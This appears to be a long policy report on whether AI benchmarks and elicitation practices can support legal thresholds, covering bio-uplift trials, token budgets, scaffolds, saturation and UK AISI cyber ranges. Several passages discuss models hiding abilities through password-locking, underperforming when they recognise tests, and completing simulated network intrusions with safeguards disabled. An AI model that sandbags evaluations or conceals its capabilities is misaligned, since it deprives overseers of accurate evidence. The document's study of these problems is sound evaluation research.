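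The individual failures are better documented than the formula. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Of the 55 papers Caban surveyed, 26 did not report how much graders agreed beyond chance. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on such a measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, for any score that decides regulatory compliance. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so the share with problems may be lower elsewhere. Caban concludes that agent tests deserve less trust than they get, but rejects the view that they are worthless.

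### Dangers that the familiar benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can measure its subject well and still be useless to a regulator concerned with a different risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the model capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. An AI model classified the questions, after the researchers had checked it against human experts on a sample of 597. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up. Across all six benchmarks, only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber ability, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

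The result covers only six benchmarks, none of which was designed to test for weapons, hacking or loss of control. Four cover general knowledge and reasoning, BBQ covers social bias, and one covers common falsehoods. MMLU, a general benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, supplied 59% of the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both run biosecurity tests from SecureBio, a non-profit. The researchers list these among the tests that companies use, but did not include them in the six. Caban later cited the zeros as if they held for every public benchmark, which the study doesn't show.

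It does show that a developer could not meet the EU Code with benchmarks like these alone. This matters for legislation because legislators would be most likely to name familiar benchmarks.

### A virology score, step by step

Purpose-built biology tests do better, and researchers have studied them at several points along the chain. The Virology Capabilities Test covers the third claim, since its questions are about fixing laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering in their own specialities. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on whole jobs, such as designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, and frontier agents matched human experts. These results are good evidence that models can solve virology problems set by experts.

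A novice has to know what to ask an AI model and what to do with the answer. In Zhang's study, described earlier, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The study had 57 participants and assigned only some of them to groups at random. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

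Testing the fourth claim requires a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes an eight-week trial with 153 novices. Half could use the leading models of the time, including several that Zhang's participants used, and half had only the internet. The main outcome was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. In the AI group 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

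The trial was too small to settle whether AI helps. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and a pooled analysis, which the researchers designed after seeing the results, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

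The laboratory trial and the question-based tests of the same period gave different results for how much AI helped. Both could be right, because they measured different things. But a regulator who had used the fourfold gain in accuracy to predict how well novices would do in the laboratory would have been badly wrong.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and cannot easily get from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that tacit knowledge was only part of the explanation. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several and then used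 the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted.

A model can choose the pieces on a screen, but the models of mid-2025 often chose wrongly, especially when prompts were poorly written. A benchmark written by experts would miss that weakness, because experts write good prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes, so the trial's weak effect is poor evidence about the models now on sale.

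Amazon ran a larger study, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), but it tested only written plans. The researchers recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only public tools. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological plans showed a material improvement. After Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, the model no longer produced a material improvement.

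The same study also tested whether the model's instructions reached the level of an expert teacher in at least 10% of cases. They did in all four fields, with rates from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. The model would have counted as dangerous in all four fields under a law that named this criterion, but in only one under a law that named material uplift. Both criteria are reasonable readings of "could help a novice make a weapon".

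### From the laboratory to an attack

The laboratory tasks leave out most of an attack. The 2025 trial supplied the materials and equipment, and it split the work into separate exercises that participants never had to combine. Gupta and colleagues asked experts to estimate each plan's chance of success. For biological plans made with the model's help, the lowest average from any expert panel was 7% for delivering a weapon and 2.6% for causing mass casualties. Researchers can't check these estimates because they may not carry out the plans.

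Forecasts are another way to link test results to risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. By their estimate, a very large effect in the laboratory would mean a much smaller proportional change in the risk, although a doubling would still be extremely serious. Forecasters in the same project had expected AI to help novices in the original trial far more than it did, predicting completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

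Some biosecurity researchers worry that regulators will be too reassured by the later steps. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Trials with novices also don't test whether AI helps trained scientists design something new. METR (2026), in an account by a co-author of the 2025 trial, calls for studies of expert teams but expects them to be much harder to run.

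Other industries can check their tests against what happens later. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, describe how reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination led to new dosing advice for teenage boys. They want AI evaluation to develop similarly, with measures that apply to real use and are regularly corrected, and with well-funded institutions to do the work. But by the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of the evaluations in one survey took account of how people and AI systems interact.

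Regulators could follow this programme fairly directly for everyday harms such as false medical advice. Biological attacks are too rare to provide the necessary data, so tests for them will have to rely on substitutes such as laboratory trials, even after the science improves.

Tests can measure the risk of cyberattacks more directly. A tester can ask a model to break into a practice network, without having to infer what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help. The tester still has to decide whether the practice network is enough like a real one that people are defending.

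### Anthropic's experience with thresholds

Anthropic has tried to make this kind of judgement under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set capability levels in advance and promised stronger safeguards once a model reached them. When it published the third version in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not establish from its evaluations whether they had crossed it.

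Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the passes were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. In doubtful cases, the company applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

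Anthropic has an interest in flexible rules, and it gave this account while explaining why it was replacing some commitments with goals it did not consider binding. Its description of the evidence is still believable because it matches what the trials found and because Anthropic had to admit that it could not show its own models were low-risk. The ambiguity also undermined the policy itself. Anthropic had originally hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rival companies to act, but a company can't make that case strongly if it is unsure whether the threshold has been crossed.

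A statutory pass mark would have forced Anthropic to give a yes or no answer on the same evidence, without removing the uncertainty. The company has since moved towards written arguments about overall risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has sections on regular risk reports and how outsiders should review them.

### Which decisions the tests can support

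A test with all these faults can still be useful. Suppose that one in ten new models could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and that 90% of the dangerous models score above 30 on the Pipette Test, but so do 40% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 models, 45 would score above 30, and nine of those would be dangerous. Of the 55 models with low scores, only one would be dangerous. A high score would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 20%. Banning a model on that basis would be wrong four times out of five, but examining it more closely would be sensible.

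These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a test's value depends on the decision based on it. The evidence supports some decisions much better than others.

Ranking models by general ability is fairly reliable. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often rank models similarly. A regulator with limited staff could use such scores to decide which models to examine first. The finding also means that a high score on a biology quiz may mostly reflect general ability. Ranking models by safety is much less reliable, because the order can depend on which safety benchmark the regulator picks.

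Tests can sometimes establish that a danger exists. A reader of Apollo Research's essay pointed out that one demonstration of a model doing something dangerous can be enough to prompt action. Breaking into a realistic network is such a demonstration, but answering virology questions is not. Even the Amazon study's radiological result rests on experts' opinions of written plans.

For leading models, current tests are weakest at ruling out danger. A low score used to be reassuring if the testers had tried hard to draw out what the model could do. METR notes that until recently, companies could point to biology benchmarks on which AI did worse than experts. Models now beat the experts on most of these benchmarks, so companies can make this argument only for weaker models.

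A small trial that finds no effect cannot rule out that a model gives novices material help. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection says the trial was small, not statistically significant and involved no laboratory work, yet it concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial compared the two models with each other, so at best it could have shown that Beam adds little to what people could already get from Kimi.

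Current tests are best used to trigger further review. A quick test can raise many false alarms as long as it misses few dangerous models, because reviewers can correct its mistakes. Once every leading model sets it off, the test stops being useful and reviewers need better evidence. METR suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that companies use on each release. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, but a single trial can cover several companies' models. The proposal assumes that a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do once anyone can download the model's weights.

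## How much does a test result depend on who runs the test?

Two testers can put the same questions to the same model and honestly report very different scores, because one worked harder to get good answers out of it. A law that relies on test scores therefore also relies on the tester's effort, whether or not the law mentions it.

### How testers raise a score

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put many methods of elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, on a single scale. They estimated how much more computing power a company would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the method. If a model with a search tool does as well as one trained with 20 times the computing power, the tool is worth a factor of 20. A tester can work through the methods roughly in this order:

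1. Change the prompt. Asking a model to reason step by step was worth a factor of more than 9 on many benchmarks.
2. Add a few solved examples to the prompt. On one set of language tasks, this was worth more than 26.
3. Provide tools. Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and similar aids was worth more than 20 on factual and mathematical questions, for about 0.1% of the original training cost.
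4. Build scaffolding, which is a program that lets the model act over many steps by passing it the results of each action and keeping track of its progress. One such program was worth more than 10 on a coding test, but made the model about 80 times as expensive to run.
5. Fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little more on material suited to the task. Training small models on a larger model's detailed explanations was worth about 10.
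6. Allow more attempts. Generating 100 answers and having a second model pick the best was worth more than 26 on a mathematics test.
7. Raise the computing budget. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and stop the run when the model has used its allowance.

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single one. The gains apply to particular kinds of task, so multiplying them together would be misleading. But most of the methods were worth more than a factor of 5, and the extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Many people who couldn't afford to build a frontier model could therefore afford to improve one, and might do so after its developer had finished testing it.

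### A gap that nobody can measure directly

The elicitation gap is the best score a model could achieve minus the score the tester recorded. Testers never observe the best possible score, so every published figure for the gap is the difference between scores obtained with two levels of effort. If a tester tries harder and the score rises from 12 to 46, the gap in the first run was at least 34 points. It may have been larger, because someone else might find a way to reach 60.

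The best achievable score also depends on what counts as fair help. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating French words. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is a reasonable prompt, but pasting in a French–English dictionary supplies the ability that the test was meant to measure. The target in METR's guidelines (2024) is the ability that people could get from a model with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", so somebody has to decide what is plausible.

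Suppose the law forbids the release of any model that scores above 30 on the Pipette Test, and a developer tests one model in five ways. The scores in this example are invented.

| What the tester does | Questions right, out of 200 | Score | Result under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks each question once | 24 | 12 | Release allowed |
| Adds solved examples and asks for step-by-step reasoning | 40 | 20 | Release allowed |
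| Adds a search engine and biology software | 54 | 27 | Release allowed |
| Adds scaffolding that checks each answer before submitting it | 72 | 36 | Release forbidden |
| Fine-tunes the model on experts' answers | 92 | 46 | Release forbidden |

The model is equally dangerous in the first four rows, since the tester has changed only its surroundings. The law names the test and the pass mark, yet a developer that stopped at the third row would have complied in full. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the tester elicited them.

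### How much scaffolding matters

Real models sometimes show gaps of this size. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on 139 tasks an office assistant might do, such as searching the web and reading files. Each model worked in three scaffolds: a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, a two-stage design that wrote a plan and then carried it out, and a team of three roles, one of which reviewed the work. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 6.

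The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software fault had spoiled. Counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two, so the tools may account for some of the difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolding, but at the harder level the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more elaborate designs. Developers therefore can't assume that the problem will go away as models improve.

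METR found a much smaller effect. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task, measured in human working time, the model can complete at a given success rate. Some readers suspected that METR was underestimating models by running them in its own general-purpose scaffolds rather than the specialised coding products that companies sell. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the two directly. When METR resampled its results to see how far chance could explain them, Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's simple loop scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. OpenAI's Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5%.

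These findings are compatible. METR compared scaffolds that competent engineers had already developed, and it tested different models on different tasks. Replacing one good scaffold with another may do little to improve results. Preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in one of METR's scaffolds and GPT-5 in the other. A regulation that required every company to use the same scaffold could therefore favour some models over others, even though it was meant to treat them equally.

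Starace also cites research covering 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold made exact scores hard to predict but left the ranking of models fairly stable. Unpredictable scores are a problem mainly for pass marks, and matter less if a regulator uses scores only to decide which models to examine first.

### How much computing budget matters

The most thorough recent study of token budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The researchers ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens than testers usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert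 questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

Other benchmarks gained little from larger token budgets. A test of medical conversations gained 0.3 points on its 100-point scale, although its usual budget is tiny. Two software benchmarks gained 0.3 and 1.3 points, but their usual budgets already reach as much as 16 million and 7.3 million tokens. The gain on those software benchmarks was larger from a lower starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%.

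Cyberattack test results are especially sensitive to how many tokens the tester lets the model use. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the law set a limit of 20%, that model would pass any test that stopped before about 14 million tokens and fail any longer one.

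Time horizons also depend on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI estimates that the best models can complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a law restricted models that can do a full working day of hacking, the tester's choice of token limit would determine whether it applied to these models.

AISI attributes part of this to long tasks using up the token budget. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most to a regulator. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so testing with a low budget understates their abilities more than those of older models and makes progress look slower than it is.

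In another counterexample from METR, raising the allowance for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon. AISI accepts that its cyber results may not hold for all software tasks, because it thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. This would make the budget critical in cyber tests, but its effect would be less predictable in biology, where a model usually can't find out whether its advice works in a laboratory.

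### How many attempts to allow

The number of attempts can matter as much as the length of each one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten tries. If its true success rate is 10%, a tester who made one attempt would have a 90% chance of seeing no success. With five attempts, the chance would still be 59% (0.9<sup>5</sup>), though an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

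Testers can also try too hard to raise a model's score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in one version of the experiment told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A hacker gets similar feedback, because a break-in either works or it doesn't. A novice with a list of virology answers has no such feedback, so a biology test that gave it to models would exaggerate the danger. How hard testers should try depends on whose misuse the law is meant to prevent, and the highest possible score may be the wrong one to use.

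### Developers and outside testers

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with one about eight months old. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of benchmarks, since CAISI included private ones that DeepSeek had not reported. CAISI also acknowledges that it tends to record lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular software benchmark, and thinks the likely causes are its prompts, scaffolding and token budget. It did reproduce DeepSeek's figure on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test.

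DeepSeek had a commercial reason to get high scores on those tests. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer would benefit from a low score, and all the choices that CAISI mentions would be available to it. It could lower its score by using a standard prompt, a simple scaffold and a modest budget, and still report them all accurately.

An outside tester doesn't face that temptation but may lack the access needed to test the model fully. To match a skilled attacker, an evaluator may need to fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, and only the developer can allow either. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held, it relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and the model's expected abilities. If a law requires an independent verifier but doesn't guarantee this access, even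 an honest tester could underestimate what the model can do.

The result also depends on the tester's skill. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the scoring program at first rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. METR found the error only because it read the records of runs that had gone unexpectedly badly. A company that wanted a low score would have less reason to read those records.

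### When a model does worse than it can

More tokens and better tools help only if the model's answers reflect its ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide certain skills unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skills without it. For tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. For multiple-choice questions, recovery took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could still recognise a good answer, training by trial and error often worked.

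This is encouraging for anyone who tests models for skills that humans also have. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations. The models in the study were also small, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had hidden the skills themselves. A tester who doesn't know whether a skill exists can't be sure they have searched enough.

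The most discussed reason why a future model might underperform is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may still answer as well as it can, but the danger is that it will underperform. If a model able to score 40 on the Pipette Test scored 10 in the half of its runs in which it recognised the test, it would average 25 and pass. A larger token budget would not correct this.

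In METR's comparison, GPT-5, running in Codex, often ended by offering further help to a user who did not exist. METR took this as a sign that the model had not recognised that the test was fully automated. This was one model in one setting, and it is no guide to how later models behave.

The practical issue for legislators is whether to publish the test. A model can easily recognise a named test whose questions are public, because the questions and discussions of them can end up in its training data. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, favoured government-built tests, arguing that companies then don't know exactly what they will face (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024, *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing*). That secrecy would also make a test harder for a model to recognise. A statute could name a test and leave the questions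 with an agency such as CAISI, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the questions were good.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why the problem is worse for some risks than for others. To assess whether criminals could misuse a model, testers only have to elicit more capability from it than the criminals could, and better access can give them an advantage. When the risk is that the model will cause harm on its own, testers have no human attacker to compare themselves with, so they need to get close to the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart consider it unclear how anyone could show that they had done so.

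### Could the law specify the effort?

If the law names a hard test, a developer can make it easy to pass by running it badly. If the law requires testing but doesn't name the tests, a developer that is free to choose its level of effort can comply with little work. Either kind of law would therefore need rules on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, to get much from the test.

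The most obvious rule would set a minimum number of tokens, such as "at least 2.5 million tokens per task". It would be easy to enforce but would soon be out of date. An early version of FrontierMath allowed 100,000 tokens, the usual figure later became 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues still found gains at 10 million. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens in its main cyber trend so that it can compare results across models. The cap is sensible for measuring progress over time, but a legislator who copied it into law would have a poor way to find out how dangerous the newest model is.

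A minimum testing budget would stay adequate for longer if the law set it in dollars rather than tokens. As prices fall, the same money buys more computing, so the required effort would rise without an amendment. The budget need not be large. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost around $5,000. But a minimum spend on computing wouldn't require the developer to use a good scaffold or hire people who know how to build one.

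Another approach is to require testers to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" along these lines. McFadyen and colleagues use a formula that a regulation could borrow:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log<sub>10</sub> 2

The result, g, is the number of points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if the latest trend continued. Under this method, a value below 1 counts as weak remaining growth. If a model scored 33 on the Pipette Test with 25 million tokens and 36 with 50 million, g would be 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10, and the tester would have to continue.

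This rule is more durable than a token count because it contains no figure that depends on the current generation of models. But it has two weaknesses. First, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, so a strict rule would have kept the tests running indefinitely. Second, a score can level off because a bad scaffold wastes the extra tokens or because the model is holding back. A developer could also meet the rule by choosing a setup that stops improving early.

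The EU Code and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both tie testing effort to what real attackers could do. This standard is the most durable because the legal duty changes along with the technology and attackers' methods. It is also vague, so a developer that assumes attackers have few resources and little skill can justify a low-effort test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 75% for explaining how its elicitation would match that of likely attackers. The framework listed suitable methods and linked the effort to attackers' resources, but it didn't specify those resources or how much computing the company would use for fine-tuning.

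The attacker also changes after the test. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a developer can't realistically predict what the whole machine-learning research community will do with a model whose weights are public. Developers could repeat the elicitation from time to time as methods improve. They could also add a safety margin, which both Davidson and colleagues and METR (2024) have proposed. With a margin of 10 points, the Pipette Test's limit of 30 would become 20, and the model in the table would get closer scrutiny if it went even slightly beyond the second row. Repeating the test comes too late once anyone can download the model, so developers would then have to rely on the margin alone.

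Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and justify each one to outside experts. If the experts were not convinced, regulators could stop development. The law would not have to specify a test method, but the reviewers would have a great deal of power. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that anyone can currently provide the justification for risks from autonomous models. Applied strictly, the rule could halt all work on frontier models, which some of its supporters might welcome.

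A legislature could divide these approaches among statute, regulation, and guidance. The statute could require developers to test with as much effort as a capable attacker would use, give outside testers access, and publish scores at several budgets. An agency could set the dollar amounts and describe the attackers, and revise both every year. Details of prompts and scaffolds belong in guidance, such as NIST's draft on benchmarks. In November 2026 NIST asked for comments on a further draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

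Publishing scores at several budgets would probably be the cheapest of these requirements and the hardest to evade unnoticed. A developer that reported only a score of 12 on the Pipette Test would look safe. If it had to report scores of 12, 20 and 27 at increasing budgets, any reader could see that the score was still rising when testing stopped.

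## How fast do AI tests go out of date compared with how fast laws change?

Anthropic's claim that evaluation methods go out of date within months was accurate for hacking tests in 2026, but it is less clearly true of other tests. The speed of lawmaking also varies a lot. California passed a second frontier AI bill a year after its governor vetoed the first, while the EU took more than four years from proposing its AI Act to applying duties to general-purpose models.

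### How researchers measure saturation

A test is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the top scores be too close to separate statistically and that they be near the highest level models seem able to reach on the test. If the top models are bunched at, say, 40%, the test is stagnant rather than saturated, because a better kind of model might spread the scores out again. A test isn't saturated just because models match human experts, since models can still differ a good deal above that level.

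The study measures saturation with an index, S, based on the best score on a test (s<sub>1</sub>), the fifth-best score (s<sub>5</sub>) and the number of questions (n):

R = (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>5</sub>) / √((s<sub>1</sub>(1 − s<sub>1</sub>) + s<sub>5</sub>(1 − s<sub>5</sub>)) / √n)

S = e<sup>−R²</sup>

R is the gap between the two scores divided by a rough estimate of the noise in that gap. S runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers treat 0.7 or more as high saturation. Suppose the best model gets 70% on the new 200-question Pipette Test and the fifth-best gets 40%. R is then 1.68 and S is 0.06. If the two scores later rise to 96% and 94%, R falls to 0.24 and S rises to 0.94.

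The index depends heavily on how the researchers estimate noise. They use the square root of the number of questions, so 200 questions count as about 14, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the comparison. If all 200 counted, the later Pipette scores would give only a moderate index of 0.43. When Akhtar and colleagues varied this setting, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their order from least to most saturated changed little. A regulator could use the index to see which of its tests was going out of date fastest, but a rule that retired every test above 0.7 would be arbitrary.

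Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Many tests therefore stop separating the best models within two years, but others still separate them after five. Tests with more questions tended to be less saturated. The same seemed true of tests written by experts, but the evidence was weaker. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private. The study covered widely used tests of subjects such as general knowledge, reasoning and coding, so it is only an indirect guide to dangerous-capability evaluations.

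### Eight months of hacking tests in Britain

AISI, the UK government's testing body, has tested models for hacking ability since 2023. It began with questions in a chat window and moved on to "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

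Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. In one of them, The Last Ones, the model must steal data from an internal database on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, but failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in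 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). About a month after a model first completed one of AISI's ranges, models had completed all of them.

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. Its hardest replacement, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted way in. The model started on a machine with network access but had no login. It had to break into a separate research network and recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows systems there.

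AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's two newest models solved the range in every completed run, and that an older OpenAI model never did.

| Model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

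The fastest run of the UK's hardest cyber test took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the test to go unsolved "for a lot longer". The UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027 (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*).

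Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them from AISI's technical report:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation.
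- The systems lacked recent security updates.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a real company. But AISI expects that a bigger budget, better scaffolding or a human guiding the model could improve the results, so it describes them as a floor. The test doesn't establish that either model could break into a large, actively defended organisation, but its results mean that failure on Zero Energy can't be used to argue that the models are harmless.

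Zero Energy still separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models, and it separates those two by speed and cost, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time the other needed. A regulator could get more use out of an ageing test by recording the cost per success as well as the success rate.

### Replacing a worn-out test

A benchmark can go out of date almost as quickly as a range. ExploitBench gives a model a known software flaw and tests whether it can build a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used it in July to compare a Chinese model with others. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score. On a new version that used flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39.0%, according to noze's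 *GPT-6 Astra*. The score may be lower because the older flaws were in the model's training data, or because the newer ones are harder to exploit.

Models could still score much higher on other hacking tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in a suite called FrontierCyber, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could therefore have found a better test than ExploitBench in 2026.

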